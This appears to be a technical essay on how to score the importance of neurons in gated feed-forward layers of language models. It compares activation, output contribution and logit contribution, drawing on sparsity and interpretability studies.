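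The figure is much less impressive for models without experts. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models had to keep per token to limit the rise in loss to the same 2.9%. The smallest Gemma 3 model needed 37.9% of its neurons and the largest needed 21.5%. In all four families of ordinary dense models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number of them. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest.

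These results show that keeping the strongest neurons is enough to preserve most of a model's predictions, but not that activation is the best way to choose which neurons to keep. In the worked example, keeping only the two neurons with the strongest activations, B and D, reduces the logit difference from 4.63 to 2.04. Keeping C and D instead would reduce it only to 3.88.

### Gate value, up value or product

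Three different numbers could count as a gated neuron's "activation", and in the example each gives a different order:

| Ranked by | Order |
|---|---|
| Size of the gate value | A, B, C, D |
| Size of the up value | D, B, C, A |
| Size of the product | B, D, C, A |
| Total effect | C, D, A, B |

Neuron A's gate activation is high, but the value it multiplies is close to zero. Someone who looked only at the gate would mistake A for the most active neuron in the layer.

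D is the reverse case. ReLU would have turned its gate reading of −1 into zero, but SiLU gives a slightly negative gate value, and multiplying that by the up value of −5 produces a sizeable activation. A gate value near zero therefore doesn't mean that a neuron is off. However, because SiLU dips only slightly below zero, a neuron with a negative gate reading can reach a large activation only if its up value is large.

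After the forward pass has finished, there is little reason to measure a neuron's importance by anything but the product of its gate and up values, because that product multiplies the neuron's output vector. The choice is harder for engineers who want to skip unneeded neurons while the model is running. When a model generates text for a single user, most of the time goes to moving weights from memory to the processor, and a feed-forward layer has three large matrices. Engineers could compute either the gate values or the up values using one matrix, then use them to skip parts of the other two. Computing the product requires both the gate and up matrices, so it can only help them skip parts of the down projection.

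CATS, a 2024 method, computes all the gate values, drops the neurons whose gate value is small, and runs the other two matrices only for the rest. COUNTDOWN does the same with the up values. TEAL, introduced by Liu and colleagues, zeroes the small entries of the layer's input before the gate and up matrices, then the small products before the down projection.

The Prox method estimates the product with little computation. It multiplies the largest entries of the input by 4-bit copies of the gate and up matrices, ranks the neurons by the resulting estimates, and then computes the chosen neurons with the original weights. In Qwen3-8B, the neurons chosen this way overlapped by 82% with those chosen using the exact products.

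*Prox* compares the four methods on ten models without retraining any of them. The intact models averaged 71.6 on six standard tests.

| Computation saved in the layer | CATS (gate) | COUNTDOWN (up) | TEAL (input and product) | Prox (estimated product) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 59.2 | 68.6 | 70.3 | 71.1 |
| 50% | 46.4 | 64.8 | 68.7 | 69.9 |
| 60% | 30.7 | 50.1 | 66.4 | 68.8 |
| 70% | out of reach | out of reach | 57.4 | 65.2 |

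The gate is a much worse measure of importance than the up value. The comparison is fair because both methods run exactly one matrix in full. CATS, which uses the gate, had a lower test score than COUNTDOWN on every model at every level. Its disadvantage was less consistent in perplexity on Wikipedia text, a measure of prediction error, where CATS was slightly better than COUNTDOWN on three of the ten models at 40% saved.

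The comparison with the product is less fair, because methods that save the same amount of computation can skip different numbers of neurons. A method that runs one of the three matrices in full and skips a share k of the neurons saves 2k/3 of the computation. To save 50%, CATS and COUNTDOWN therefore have to skip 75% of the neurons. TEAL can skip fewer, but it also sets part of its input to zero, which worsens its results.

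A better test of the product assumes an ideal case in which its exact value for every neuron is known in advance, without any computation. Skipping the 70% of neurons with the smallest products then raised perplexity by less than 3% in most of the models. By comparison, when CATS skipped 60% of the neurons in Qwen3-8B, perplexity rose from 8.2 to 9.1, or 11%, and COUNTDOWN raised it to 9.8. So the product is a much better guide than either of its factors, even when more neurons are skipped.

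Comparing a neuron's activation across tokens is also informative. The Prox method uses a fixed activation threshold for each layer, so it keeps more neurons for tokens with many strong activations. In two Qwen3 models, this scored 1.8 points higher on average than keeping the same number of neurons for every token, with the same average compute. A neuron that ranks highly on a token with few strong activations may therefore matter less than a lower-ranked neuron on a token with many.

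Whichever of the gate value and the up value varies more from neuron to neuron, in ratio terms, will usually be the better predictor of the size of their product. The gate's poor performance is usually attributed to the fact that ranking by gate value discards neurons with a small gate value and a large up value, such as D. That can't fully explain it, because ranking by up value also discards neurons with a large gate value and a small up value.

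Training can change whether gate values or up values are better for choosing which neurons to keep. In *SGA-Sparse*, Yin and Li (2026) first ran Llama-3.2-3B without retraining and kept only the top-ranked 15% of neurons for each token. Choosing by up value gave an average accuracy 9.8 points higher than choosing by gate value. They then trained two versions of the model, each using one of the selection methods during training. After 10 billion tokens, the version that used the gate was 1.5 points ahead. With 25% of neurons kept, the two methods were 12.9 points apart before training and about equal afterward.

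When a model is trained with only selected neurons active for each token, the neurons left out receive no gradient for that token, so the weights adapt to whichever signal makes the selection. The gate value's weakness as a measure of importance therefore comes from ordinary training, which has no such selection, rather than from gating itself. Most research on neuron importance uses ordinarily trained models, so the gate value alone is a poor score for that work.

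### Sign

Taking the absolute value discards the activation's sign, which determines whether the neuron adds its output vector to the residual stream or subtracts it. In a gated neuron, even the activation's sign doesn't identify the signs of the gate and up values, which can each be positive or negative. In *GLUScope*, Gerstner and Schütze (2026) present a tool that separates the four sign combinations. They ran the open model OLMo-7B on about 20 million tokens and recorded, for each neuron, how often each combination occurred and which texts gave the largest values.

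One example is a neuron in the last layer whose output vector closely matches the unembedding direction of "again", so a positive activation makes "again" more likely and a negative one makes it less likely.

| Gate | Up | Activation | Frequency | Largest activation | Typical context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| + | + | positive | the two rows marked * make up about 15% | 3.48 | no clear pattern * |
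| + | − | negative | 67.7% | −5.12 | next word is often an adverb such as "meanwhile" or "instead" |
| − | + | negative | see above | smaller than 5.12 in size | no clear pattern * |
| − | − | positive | 17.3% | 1.58 | "again" is a plausible next word |

The neuron is easiest to interpret when both factors are negative, for example at the word "once", where "again" often follows. These activations never exceed 1.58, so a researcher who looked only at the texts with the largest positive and negative activations would see none of them and might well conclude that the neuron has nothing to do with "again". Because SiLU never goes below −0.28, an activation of 1.58 with a negative gate requires an up value of at least 5.7 in absolute value, which makes this neuron a real example of D's situation. However, the evidence for the neuron's role comes only from its weights and these texts. An ablation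 restricted to one sign combination would be a stronger test.

Ignoring an activation's sign can also reverse the conclusion about what a neuron does. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B that promotes the name "John", both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Its activation is negative whenever its gate is open, so it promotes "John" by subtracting its output vector.

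In *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax*, Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025) found stronger evidence that negative gate readings matter by intervening on them directly. They chose neurons whose gate readings were far from normally distributed. To measure this, they rescaled each neuron's readings to a mean of zero and a variance of one, then computed the Wasserstein distance from a normal distribution, which measures how far the values would have to move to match it. The neurons with the greatest distance tend to have very different readings on similar inputs.

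Kong and colleagues set every negative gate value to zero in the top 1% of these neurons in each layer, leaving positive values unchanged. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen3 8B on pairs of slightly different sentences, one grammatical and one not. A model passes if it assigns the grammatical sentence a higher probability.

The intervention caused large drops in accuracy on these tests, while the same intervention on an equal number of randomly chosen neurons had little effect. To test whether grammar suffers whenever a model gets worse overall, Kong and colleagues also zeroed the negative readings of the neurons with the most ordinary distributions until perplexity had risen by the same amount. This meant intervening on 20% to 50% of all neurons, depending on the model, but it left grammatical accuracy largely intact. In Llama, the extra errors from intervening on the unusual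 neurons involved determiners, auxiliaries, particles and punctuation rather than nouns and verbs.

The ICLR 2026 version of *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* adds a comparison on tests unrelated to grammar, where the control instead did more damage than the intervention on the unusual neurons. The grammatical errors are therefore unlikely to come from a general weakening of the model.

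The intervention may also have removed a constant part of these neurons' output. If a neuron's gate usually sits at −0.2, setting it to zero changes the neuron's typical output as well as its response to particular words, which is a general problem with zero ablation. The neurons were also chosen for their unusual distributions, so most neurons probably depend less on negative gate values. But firing frequency, as Zhao and colleagues define it, counts every negative gate value as off, so it misses differences between negative values that carry some of the information most important for grammar in these neurons.

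In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay that treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate units, called "poles". Cammarata argues that neurons are far easier to understand than most researchers had thought. Preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B suggest that about 90% of poles have one main job and another 7% have two related ones, while 2–4% remain unexplained.

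These percentages depend on the threshold between strong and weak activations, as Cammarata stresses. A neuron that responds strongly to the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, so it looks less specialised if those weaker responses are counted. The estimates also concern what a neuron represents, and a neuron with one clear function may still have little effect on a prediction.

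In companion work, Tigges and colleagues found that neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B had most of their influence when their activations were in the top or bottom 3% of their range of values. The bottom 3% are the most negative activations, so a score that keeps only large positive values would miss much of what a neuron does. Separating the positive and negative poles is therefore a clear improvement, but it may not be enough. The positive pole of the "again" neuron contains two sign combinations, one with a clear meaning and one with no obvious pattern, and the one with a clear meaning has smaller activations.

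### A few enormous activations

Activation is most convincing as a measure of importance when a few values are far larger than the rest. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun et al., 2024) reports entries in the residual stream up to 100,000 times larger than others. They occur at only a few positions, often the first token. Setting these few entries to zero made the models' performance collapse.

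These numbers are entries of the stream rather than neurons, but neurons help produce them. Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, traced them to an early feed-forward layer, where a neuron with a large product writes to the stream through one exceptionally important weight. Removing that weight alone destroyed a model's ability to generate text. Ranking neurons by their largest activation would mark such a neuron as one to keep.

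Some activation scores would miss a neuron that activates strongly on only one token. Suppose a neuron reaches 1,000 on the first token of a 2,000-token text and stays at zero on all the others. Its mean absolute activation is 0.5, which is unremarkable, and its firing frequency is 0.05%, which would put it near the bottom of the ranking. Liu and colleagues found a related problem when they tested TEAL. Most of the damage from dropping small activations during prompt processing came from the first few tokens, so they didn't drop activations on those tokens.

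The effect of removing the massive values also depends on the baseline. Sun and colleagues found that replacing them with their averages, instead of zero, did almost no harm, because they hardly change from one input to another. Like neuron C's nearly constant write, these values matter a great deal for pruning but very little for explaining a single prediction.

DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3 limit the gate and up values, which prevents the most extreme neuron activations. A neuron in these models can therefore make a very large write only if its output vector is long, and its activation does not measure that length.

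## The size of what a neuron writes

A neuron's output contribution is the size of what it writes to the residual stream, which is the size of its activation times the length of its output vector:

    O_i = |a_i| · ‖w_i‖

Here ‖w_i‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of w_i. This length doesn't depend on the input, so researchers can compute it once per neuron and then need only one extra multiplication per activation.

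| Neuron | Activation | Length of output vector | Output contribution | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.39 | 1 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| B | 3.52 | 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| C | 0.73 | 3 | 2.19 | 2.19 |
| D | 1.34 | 2 | 2.69 | 1.69 |

In the four-neuron layer, output contribution ranks D first, then C, A and B. Total effect gives the same order except that C and D are swapped, whereas activation ranks B first. Output contribution ranks D too high because the later neuron subtracts 1 from what D writes.

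Looking at each neuron's write separately goes back to *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (Geva and colleagues, 2022), which treats a feed-forward layer's output as a collection of "sub-updates". Each sub-update adds its own vector to the residual stream and often promotes a recognisable concept.

Zhang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *ReLU² Wins*, then used the size of these writes to define when a neuron is active. A ReLU neuron is inactive when it outputs exactly zero. SwiGLU neurons almost never do, so Zhang and colleagues counted a neuron as inactive if the size of its write was below a threshold. They use "activation value" for the gate value alone. In LLaMA-2 7B, most neurons wrote very little on any given token and a few wrote a lot.

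### Rescaling a neuron without changing the model

The main argument against raw activation is that two models can compute exactly the same function and still have different activations. Take any SwiGLU neuron, with gate weights w_gate, up weights w_up and output vector w, and any number c except zero. Multiply the up weights by c and divide the output vector by c. The new activation is

    a′ = SiLU(w_gate · x) · (c · w_up · x) = c · a

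and the new write is

    a′ · w′ = (c · a) · (w / c) = a · w

The neuron still writes the same vector on every input, so everything downstream stays the same. But its activation is multiplied by c, which flips its sign if c is negative. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) describes this rescaling as an exact symmetry of SwiGLU layers and shows that it also changes the size of the raw gradients of the up and down weights. Output contribution doesn't change, because |c · a| · ‖w / c‖ equals |a| · ‖w‖.

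With c = 10, neuron A's up value rises from 0.1 to 1, its activation rises from 0.39 to 3.93, and its output vector shrinks from (1, 0) to (0.1, 0). A now has the largest activation in the layer instead of the smallest, ahead of B's 3.52, but it still writes (0.39, 0), and removing it still lowers the logit difference by 0.39. With c = −10, its activation would be −3.93 and its output vector would be (−0.1, 0), so it would still write (0.39, 0).

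The same trick could put any neuron with a nonzero activation at the top of the ranking, so a difference in activation alone can't show that one neuron matters more than another.

Comparing a neuron with itself is safer. If c is 10, the neuron's activation grows tenfold on every input, so its strongest inputs remain its strongest. The difference score that Siam and colleagues used doesn't change either, because they divided by the neuron's own standard deviation, which cancels the factor. Firing frequency as Zhao, Schuller and Sisman computed it is also unaffected, because they used the gate value, which the rescaling does not change. If they had instead counted how often the product was above zero, c = −1 could have turned a neuron that fires on 20% of tokens into one that fires on 80%. Splitting a neuron into two poles still makes sense, but which pole is called positive is arbitrary.

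Neurons with a single input can't be rescaled as freely. With SiLU, doubling the input weights multiplies the activation by 2.41 when the original reading z is 1 and by 2.23 when it is 2, so dividing the output vector by a constant can't undo the change. ReLU allows rescaling by a positive c, since max(0, c·z) is then c times max(0, z), but a negative c would make the neuron fire on the opposite inputs. The same is true of squared ReLU, which Nemotron-3 uses, except that the activation is multiplied by c². Gating therefore makes raw activation less meaningful, because the linear up value can be rescaled by any factor, positive or negative, even when the gate's nonlinearity doesn't allow it.

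The limits that DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3 place on the up value remove most of this freedom. Doubling the up weights would change the function, because the up value would reach its limit sooner. But both limits are symmetric around zero, so c = −1 still leaves the function exactly unchanged, and the sign of an activation is as arbitrary in these models as in any other.

Engineers sometimes do this kind of rescaling on purpose. *Activation Sparsity with Weight Approximation for Faster LLM Decoding on Offloaded Weights* (Kim, Durvasula and Vijaykumar, 2026) describes AWQ, a method for storing weights at lower precision, as protecting the most important weights by scaling them. If an engineer scales up a neuron's output vector this way, its activation has to shrink to match, which can be done by dividing the up weights by the same factor. Ranking neurons by activation could then give quite different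 results for a model and its compressed copy, even though the two compute almost the same thing.

### How much the length matters in trained models

The proof shows that neurons' output vectors could differ greatly in length, but training might keep their lengths similar. Ranking by activation would then give nearly the same order as ranking by contribution, so someone could accept the proof and still rank by activation.

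Weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights in most training recipes, is one reason to expect some regularity. Among all the rescaled versions of a neuron, the one with the smallest total squared weight has an up vector and an output vector of equal length, so weight decay pushes towards that version and makes extreme values of c unlikely. However, output vectors can still differ in length between neurons, because weight decay matches each one only to its own neuron's up vector.

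Published figures for how much output vectors differ in length are hard to find. *Chaos in reason* (2026), which studies how small disturbances grow inside reasoning models, assumes the weight rows have roughly uniform norms and calls this a standard simplification. The assumption is used to derive a formula, so it is weak evidence about real models.

Even without such figures, it is possible to work out how large the differences would have to be. Let s_a be the standard deviation of the logarithm of the activation sizes on one token, and s_w the same for the lengths. If the two are independent, the correlation between log activation and log output contribution is

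    s_a / √(s_a² + s_w²)

Activations that follow a Laplace distribution, as they roughly do in Llama-3-8B, have an s_a of 1.28. If output vectors typically differ in length by a factor of 1.2, the correlation is 0.99, and at a factor of 2 it is still 0.88. Activations on a single token vary so much between neurons that moderate differences in length barely change the ranking. Averages over many tokens usually vary less, so length should matter more when those averages are used to choose neurons to delete permanently.

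Several results support the objection. In *SparseLoRA*, Khaki, Li and colleagues (2025) used activation size alone to choose which neurons to keep while fine-tuning a model. They knew of methods that add information from weights or gradients, but found activation alone "simple yet effective". They attributed this to activations having more influential outliers than weights. *Prox* notes that activations alone don't determine a layer's error, since each one multiplies a different output vector. Yet in its ideal-case test, ranking by activation alone allowed 70% of the neurons to be skipped with little harm to most models.

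*WINA* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) multiplies each entry of a matrix's input by the length of the column it will multiply, and drops the entries with the smallest products. In the down projection, that product is exactly the output contribution. To test whether taking column length into account helps, they applied the method throughout the model, including the attention layers, and compared it with TEAL, which uses activation alone.

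They also rotated the models' internal coordinates beforehand, because their proof that WINA is optimal requires the columns of each matrix to be orthogonal. The rotation could have helped WINA for reasons unrelated to the scores, so they ran TEAL on the same rotated models. The table shows average accuracy on eight tests of commonsense reasoning. With nothing dropped, Llama-2-7B scored 69.72 and Llama-3-8B scored 72.99.

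| Inputs dropped | Llama-2-7B, activation only | Llama-2-7B, with lengths | Llama-3-8B, activation only | Llama-3-8B, with lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 69.70 | 69.59 | 72.91 | 73.09 |
| 40% | 69.11 | 69.09 | 72.05 | 72.43 |
| 50% | 67.97 | 68.79 | 70.36 | 71.05 |
| 65% | 63.05 | 65.14 | 63.52 | 65.63 |

Including the lengths makes almost no difference until about half the inputs are removed, and adds around 2 points when 65% are removed. At 65%, TEAL scored 61.07 and 62.02 on the unrotated models. The rotation therefore accounts for nearly half of WINA's lead over ordinary TEAL, and the lengths account for the rest.

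WINA's lead over ordinary TEAL was larger on one coding test. With 65% of inputs dropped, Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model, solved 41.5% of the problems under WINA and 32.3% under TEAL, compared with 50.6% with no inputs dropped. The test has only 164 problems, so the gap is 15 problems, and it again includes any effect of the rotation.

The rotated models probably also exaggerate how much length matters. When a matrix's columns are orthogonal, their lengths equal its singular values, which usually differ much more than the lengths of the original columns. This matters especially for an experiment on randomly initialised networks. Chen and colleagues dropped 25% of inputs from a single layer and cut the output error from 1.68 to 0.70 by adding the lengths to the score. The method works as intended when lengths differ, but the experiment can't show how much they differ in trained models.

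Chen, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *WiSparse*, raise the length to a power that they tune separately for each layer:

    score = |a_i| · ‖w_i‖^α

Setting α to 0 gives activation alone, and setting it to 1 gives output contribution. A search over values from 0 to 1.5 selected the ones that kept each block's output closest to the original. In Llama-3.1-8B with 50% of inputs dropped, using these values raised the average score over six tests from 58.64 to 61.57, compared with 65.57 for the intact model.

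Nearly half of that 2.93-point gain comes from one test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The score on that test rose from 42.0 to 50.5, but guessing would give 50 and the intact model scored only 52.4. The average gain on the other five tests was 1.8 points. A tuned exponent also can never do worse than α = 0 on the tuning data, so the result shows that length contains useful information rather than that output contribution is the right formula.

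*WiSparse* gives the example of channel 2244 in the attention output projection of block 17 of Llama-3.1-8B, which has a small activation but one of the largest column lengths in that matrix. Because the channel is in an attention layer, it is not a feed-forward neuron. The paper also reports especially uneven column lengths in the up projection, but each column there corresponds to a coordinate of the residual stream rather than to a neuron. Neither result shows that neurons' output vectors vary as much in length.

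In October 2026, Kim and colleagues compared several methods on Llama-3.1-8B by how much weight data each had to load to keep the increase in perplexity within a limit. TEAL came closer to their own method than WINA did, with WINA's rotation matrices counted as part of its data. This makes TEAL the better choice when memory bandwidth is limited, but the comparison doesn't test which score ranks neurons better.

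The objection is mostly right for skipping neurons token by token, where activation alone does nearly as well unless the engineer skips at least half of them. It is weaker for comparing two particular neurons, because some neurons can be badly misranked even when the average result is good. Including the lengths also adds very little computation, well under 0.1% according to Chen and colleagues.

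### Writes that cancel or add up

Output contribution measures the length of a write and ignores its direction. This causes problems as soon as a researcher considers more than one neuron, because the length of a sum of vectors depends on how they point relative to one another. Expanding the squared length of a layer's output gives

    ‖Σ_i a_i w_i‖² = Σ_i a_i² ‖w_i‖² + 2 Σ_{i<j} a_i a_j (w_i · w_j)

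The first sum on the right contains the squared output contributions, and the second contains the cross terms, one for each pair of neurons. A cross term is positive when the two writes point in similar directions and negative when they point in opposing ones. In the four-neuron layer, the squared contributions add up to 12.32. The cross terms add up to 3.55, which is positive because A, B and C all change the first coordinate in the same direction. The total, 15.87, is the squared length of the layer's output, (2.94, 2.69).

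Suppose the layer had two more neurons, E and F, writing (5, 0) and (−4.9, 0). They would have the two largest output contributions in the layer, but together they would write only (0.1, 0). Deleting both would change the logit difference by 0.1, while deleting F alone would change it by 4.9, more than deleting any of the original four. Their high scores therefore match the effect of removing either neuron alone but greatly overstate the effect of removing both. A pruning rule with a threshold between 4.9 and 5 would do great damage because it would keep E and drop F.

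Small writes can add up to a large one. If 100 neurons each write a vector of length 0.1 and the vectors are orthogonal, their sum has length 1. If the vectors all point the same way, it has length 10. Output contribution gives each neuron the same low score in both cases.

If the output vectors were all orthogonal, every cross term would be zero, and dropping the neurons with the smallest output contributions would be the best way to keep the layer's output close to the original. WINA's optimality proof establishes this for a single linear layer. However, the neurons' output vectors can't all be orthogonal in a normal feed-forward layer. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, has 14,336 neurons per layer writing into a stream of 4,096 dimensions, and at most 4,096 nonzero vectors can be mutually orthogonal in that space. Most pairs may still be close to orthogonal, but a layer has about 100 million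 pairs, so even small cross terms can add up.

Zhang and colleagues dealt with this by measuring the dropped writes together. They first drop every neuron whose write is shorter than a threshold, then compute

    CETT = ‖Σ_dropped a_i w_i‖ / ‖FFN(x)‖

CETT stands for "cumulative errors of tail truncation". Its numerator is the length of the sum of the dropped neurons' outputs, so it includes all the cross terms among them. The threshold is set as high as possible while keeping CETT within a chosen maximum. Neurons are still dropped in order of their individual output contributions, and the combined error determines how many are dropped.

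In LLaMA-2 7B, dropping the 70% of neurons with the smallest writes gave a CETT of about 0.2, meaning the missing part was a fifth as long as the layer's full output. Average performance on a set of standard tests fell by only about 1%. It fell faster beyond that point, and by more than 5% when 95% of the neurons were dropped. This is decent evidence that neurons with small writes matter little even as a group, at least in a model of that generation. The experiment had no activation-only comparison, so it doesn't show that length is better than activation for choosing which neurons to drop.

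A write can also cancel something already in the residual stream. Rushing and Nanda, for example, found neurons that partly erase an earlier head's output. A large write has no effect if nothing downstream reads its direction, as would be true of D without the later neuron.

Ranking neurons from all layers together by output contribution would favour late neurons, unless the researcher first divides by the length of the residual stream. Zhang and colleagues found that the average write grew longer with depth in LLaMA-2 7B, and Shabalin and Piotrowski found that the activation a neuron needed to be among its layer's strongest rose about tenfold from early to late layers in Qwen3. The residual stream also grows in these models, and each layer normalises the stream before reading it, so a write of length 2 has a much larger proportional effect on a stream of length 10 than on one of length 100.

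In Gemma 3, a normalisation after each feed-forward layer multiplies each coordinate of the layer's output by a learned weight, which can greatly change the length of a neuron's output vector. Shabalin and Piotrowski left out these weights when they compared Gemma's layers with approximations of them, because in many layers fewer than ten neurons or learned features would otherwise have dominated the comparison.

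### Small errors and accurate predictions

Judging neurons by the size of their writes assumes that a smaller error in a layer's output means a smaller error in the model's predictions. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested a closely related assumption by comparing neurons with transcoders, which are separate networks trained to reproduce a feed-forward layer's output. A transcoder has many learned units, called features, but only a few are active at once, which is supposed to make the features easier to interpret than neurons.

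To give neurons the same advantage, they kept only the few dozen neurons in a layer with the largest absolute activations on each token, and treated positive and negative activations as separate features. Because they ranked neurons by activation rather than output contribution, the selection depends on how each neuron's weights are scaled. Multiplying a neuron's up weights by 10 and dividing its down weights by 10 would make it much more likely to be kept, without changing what the original layer computes.

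They then measured two kinds of error. Fraction of variance unexplained is the squared length of the error in the layer's output, relative to how much that output normally varies. KL divergence measures how far the model's final probabilities move from the original ones. In Gemma 3 4B, the sparse set of neurons did badly on both. Its fraction of variance unexplained was above 1, so it did worse than replacing the layer's output with its average would.

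Training a linear map to correct the output of the kept neurons lowered KL divergence below that of the transcoders, though the unexplained variance remained much higher. Adding more trainable terms reduced the unexplained variance further without improving KL divergence. The same pattern appeared in other Gemma, Qwen and Llama models.

So the approximation with the larger error in the layer's output preserved the model's predictions better. Some of what the transcoders reproduced must have been variation that had little effect on later layers. This counts against any score based purely on length, including output contribution, since a neuron can add a lot to the layer's output without changing the prediction much.

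It is less clear that this result is due to the kept neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained the linear map partly to reduce KL divergence, the same measure on which the neurons then did better. The map also changes the direction and length of the vector each kept neuron writes. The strongest activations evidently contain most of the information that the rest of the model needs, but the neurons' original writes weren't enough on their own.

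Their other main finding is that many transcoder features are copies of single neurons. They counted a feature as a copy if its read and write directions both closely matched those of one neuron. Across 13 open transcoders, these copies made up roughly half or more of the feature activations in the later layers of most models. In Gemma 3 4B, they also accounted for nearly all of the transcoder's agreement with the original layer on how the output responds to small changes in the input. In one late layer, the whole transcoder and the copies alone both scored about 0.3, where 1 is perfect agreement, while the remaining features alone scored about 0.05.

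That is a good reason to study neurons directly instead of training a replacement for them, at least in later layers. However, transcoders were far better at isolating specific two-word phrases. For 75.6% of the phrases tested in Gemma 3 4B, the text that most strongly activated the chosen transcoder feature contained the phrase. This almost never happened for neurons.

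## Contribution to the predicted token

A neuron's logit contribution is the amount that its write adds directly to the logit of a chosen token. It is the activation times the dot product of the output vector with the token's unembedding direction, d:

    L_i = a_i · (w_i · d)

A researcher studying the choice between two tokens uses the difference between their unembedding directions as d. In a gated layer, the score is the product of the gate value, the up value and the dot product w_i · d (*Layer-wise Target Propagation*, 2026).

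The size of a neuron's logit contribution is its output contribution times the length of d times the cosine of the angle between w_i and d. A neuron can write a long vector and still have a logit contribution of zero if that vector is perpendicular to d. In the four-neuron layer, where d is (1, 0), the logit contributions equal the direct effects of zero ablation. C correctly ranks first with 2.19, but D gets zero even though removing it lowers the predicted token's logit by 1.69. The measure attributes D's entire effect to the later neuron that reads D's output.

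Logit contribution avoids two problems with the earlier measures. Multiplying a neuron's up weights by a nonzero constant and dividing its output vector by the same constant doesn't change the score or its sign. Contributions can also cancel, because they have signs. The extra neurons E and F, which wrote (5, 0) and (−4.9, 0), score 5 and −4.9. These sum to 0.1, which is exactly how much the predicted token's logit would fall if both neurons were deleted.

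*ACE* (2025), a paper on editing the facts a model has learned, proves that these contributions add up exactly without the final normalisation. It describes each neuron's contribution as independent of the other neurons, which is true only while every activation stays at its recorded value. Deleting D changes the later neuron's activation, and the theorem doesn't cover that change.

The score for a single token can also mislead, because adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the probabilities. Yu and Ananiadou (2023), in *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, give an example with a four-token vocabulary. A neuron that adds 3, 1, 1 and 1 to the logits has the same effect on the probabilities as one that adds 6, 4, 4 and 4, though the second adds twice as much to the first token's logit. Using the difference between two tokens solves this, and so does subtracting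 the average over the whole vocabulary, as McGrath and colleagues did in *The Hydra Effect* (2023).

### The final normalisation

The worked example leaves out the final normalisation. In most current models this is RMSNorm, which divides the residual stream by its root mean square, σ, and multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight. The learned weights are constants, so a researcher can merge them into d. The division is harder to handle because σ depends on everything in the stream.

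The usual solution is to record σ when the intact model runs and treat it as a constant:

    L_i = a_i · (w_i · d) / σ

McGrath and colleagues did this, and *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) still does. The contributions then add up again, but each no longer exactly equals the effect of removing that neuron's write from the stream, because removing it would change σ. This is why removing the head in the earlier example lowers the logit by 0.31 instead of 0.5.

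In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) measured this error for the attention heads of GPT-2 small. For each head, they subtracted its output from the final stream, recomputed σ, and compared the resulting change in the correct token's logit with the score calculated with σ fixed. The average gap was 49% of the average effect. In a version of the model they fine-tuned with a constant in place of every σ, the gap was necessarily zero.

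A single neuron changes σ far less than a head does, but its logit contribution is also smaller, so the percentage error may not be. Measuring the difference between two logits is a better remedy, because rescaling the stream by 2% changes a logit of 10 by 0.2 but a logit difference of 1 by only 0.02. Baroni and colleagues measured single logits, so their figure may well overstate the error for someone comparing "Paris" with "Rome". *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) is also reassuring. It compared the projections of three important neurons, calculated without normalisation, with direct effects that included it, and the results differed only in magnitude.

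*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) recommends fixing σ, on the grounds that rescaling is a form of self-repair and makes a component look less important than it is. This is reasonable for someone who wants to know what a neuron contributed, but less so for someone who plans to delete the neuron, since the real model will rescale.

Some neurons work mainly through the rescaling. GPT-2's last feed-forward layer has "confidence neurons", which have long output vectors but affect all the logits almost equally. They change the model's confidence by changing σ. Baroni and colleagues replaced the activations of three such neurons in GPT-2 medium with their averages, one neuron at a time, and the loss rose each time. In the version of the model without normalisation, the effect disappeared completely. When σ is fixed, such a neuron contributes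 almost nothing to any logit difference, so the measure can miss an important neuron even in the last layer, where there are no later neurons to pass its signal on.

### Why the measure is weakest in early layers

A neuron in the last feed-forward layer can affect the prediction only by writing to the final stream, so its logit contribution is its total effect, apart from the normalisation. A neuron in layer 2 of a 32-layer model writes to a stream that dozens of later attention and feed-forward layers read. It may write an intermediate result, such as "the last word was a plural", which later layers turn into a preference for particular tokens. The unembedding directions are for interpreting the stream at the end of the model, so there is no reason for an intermediate result to lie along one of them. Early neurons are therefore much more likely to be like D.

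In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, for example, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) found six neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that make the model choose a word beginning with a vowel after "an". The model normally continues "Diagnostic services play an" with "essential", but when all six neurons are set to zero, its top choice is "crucial". Across 8,000 texts ending in "an", setting the six to zero changed the predictions by a median KL divergence of 4.99, while doing the same to six random neurons usually changed almost nothing.

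The six neurons are in layers 2 to 14, so even the last of them has 17 more layers after it. Shilov and colleagues didn't measure how much of the effect was direct, but it would be surprising if most of it were. Logit contribution could easily rank these neurons low. (Ablating them one at a time would miss them too, since removing any single one does almost no damage.)

Most evidence about how often this matters comes from attention heads. Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, used the same projection to find heads that retrieve an answer from a long text when the answer shares no words with the relevant passage. They scored each head by what it contributed to the answer's logit from that passage, minus what it contributed from an equal length of other text. Ablating the top 50 heads in Qwen3-8B reduced the overlap between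 the model's answers and the correct ones from 0.401 to zero. Ablating the 50 heads chosen by the best earlier method, which is based on where heads attend, reduced it only to 0.292.

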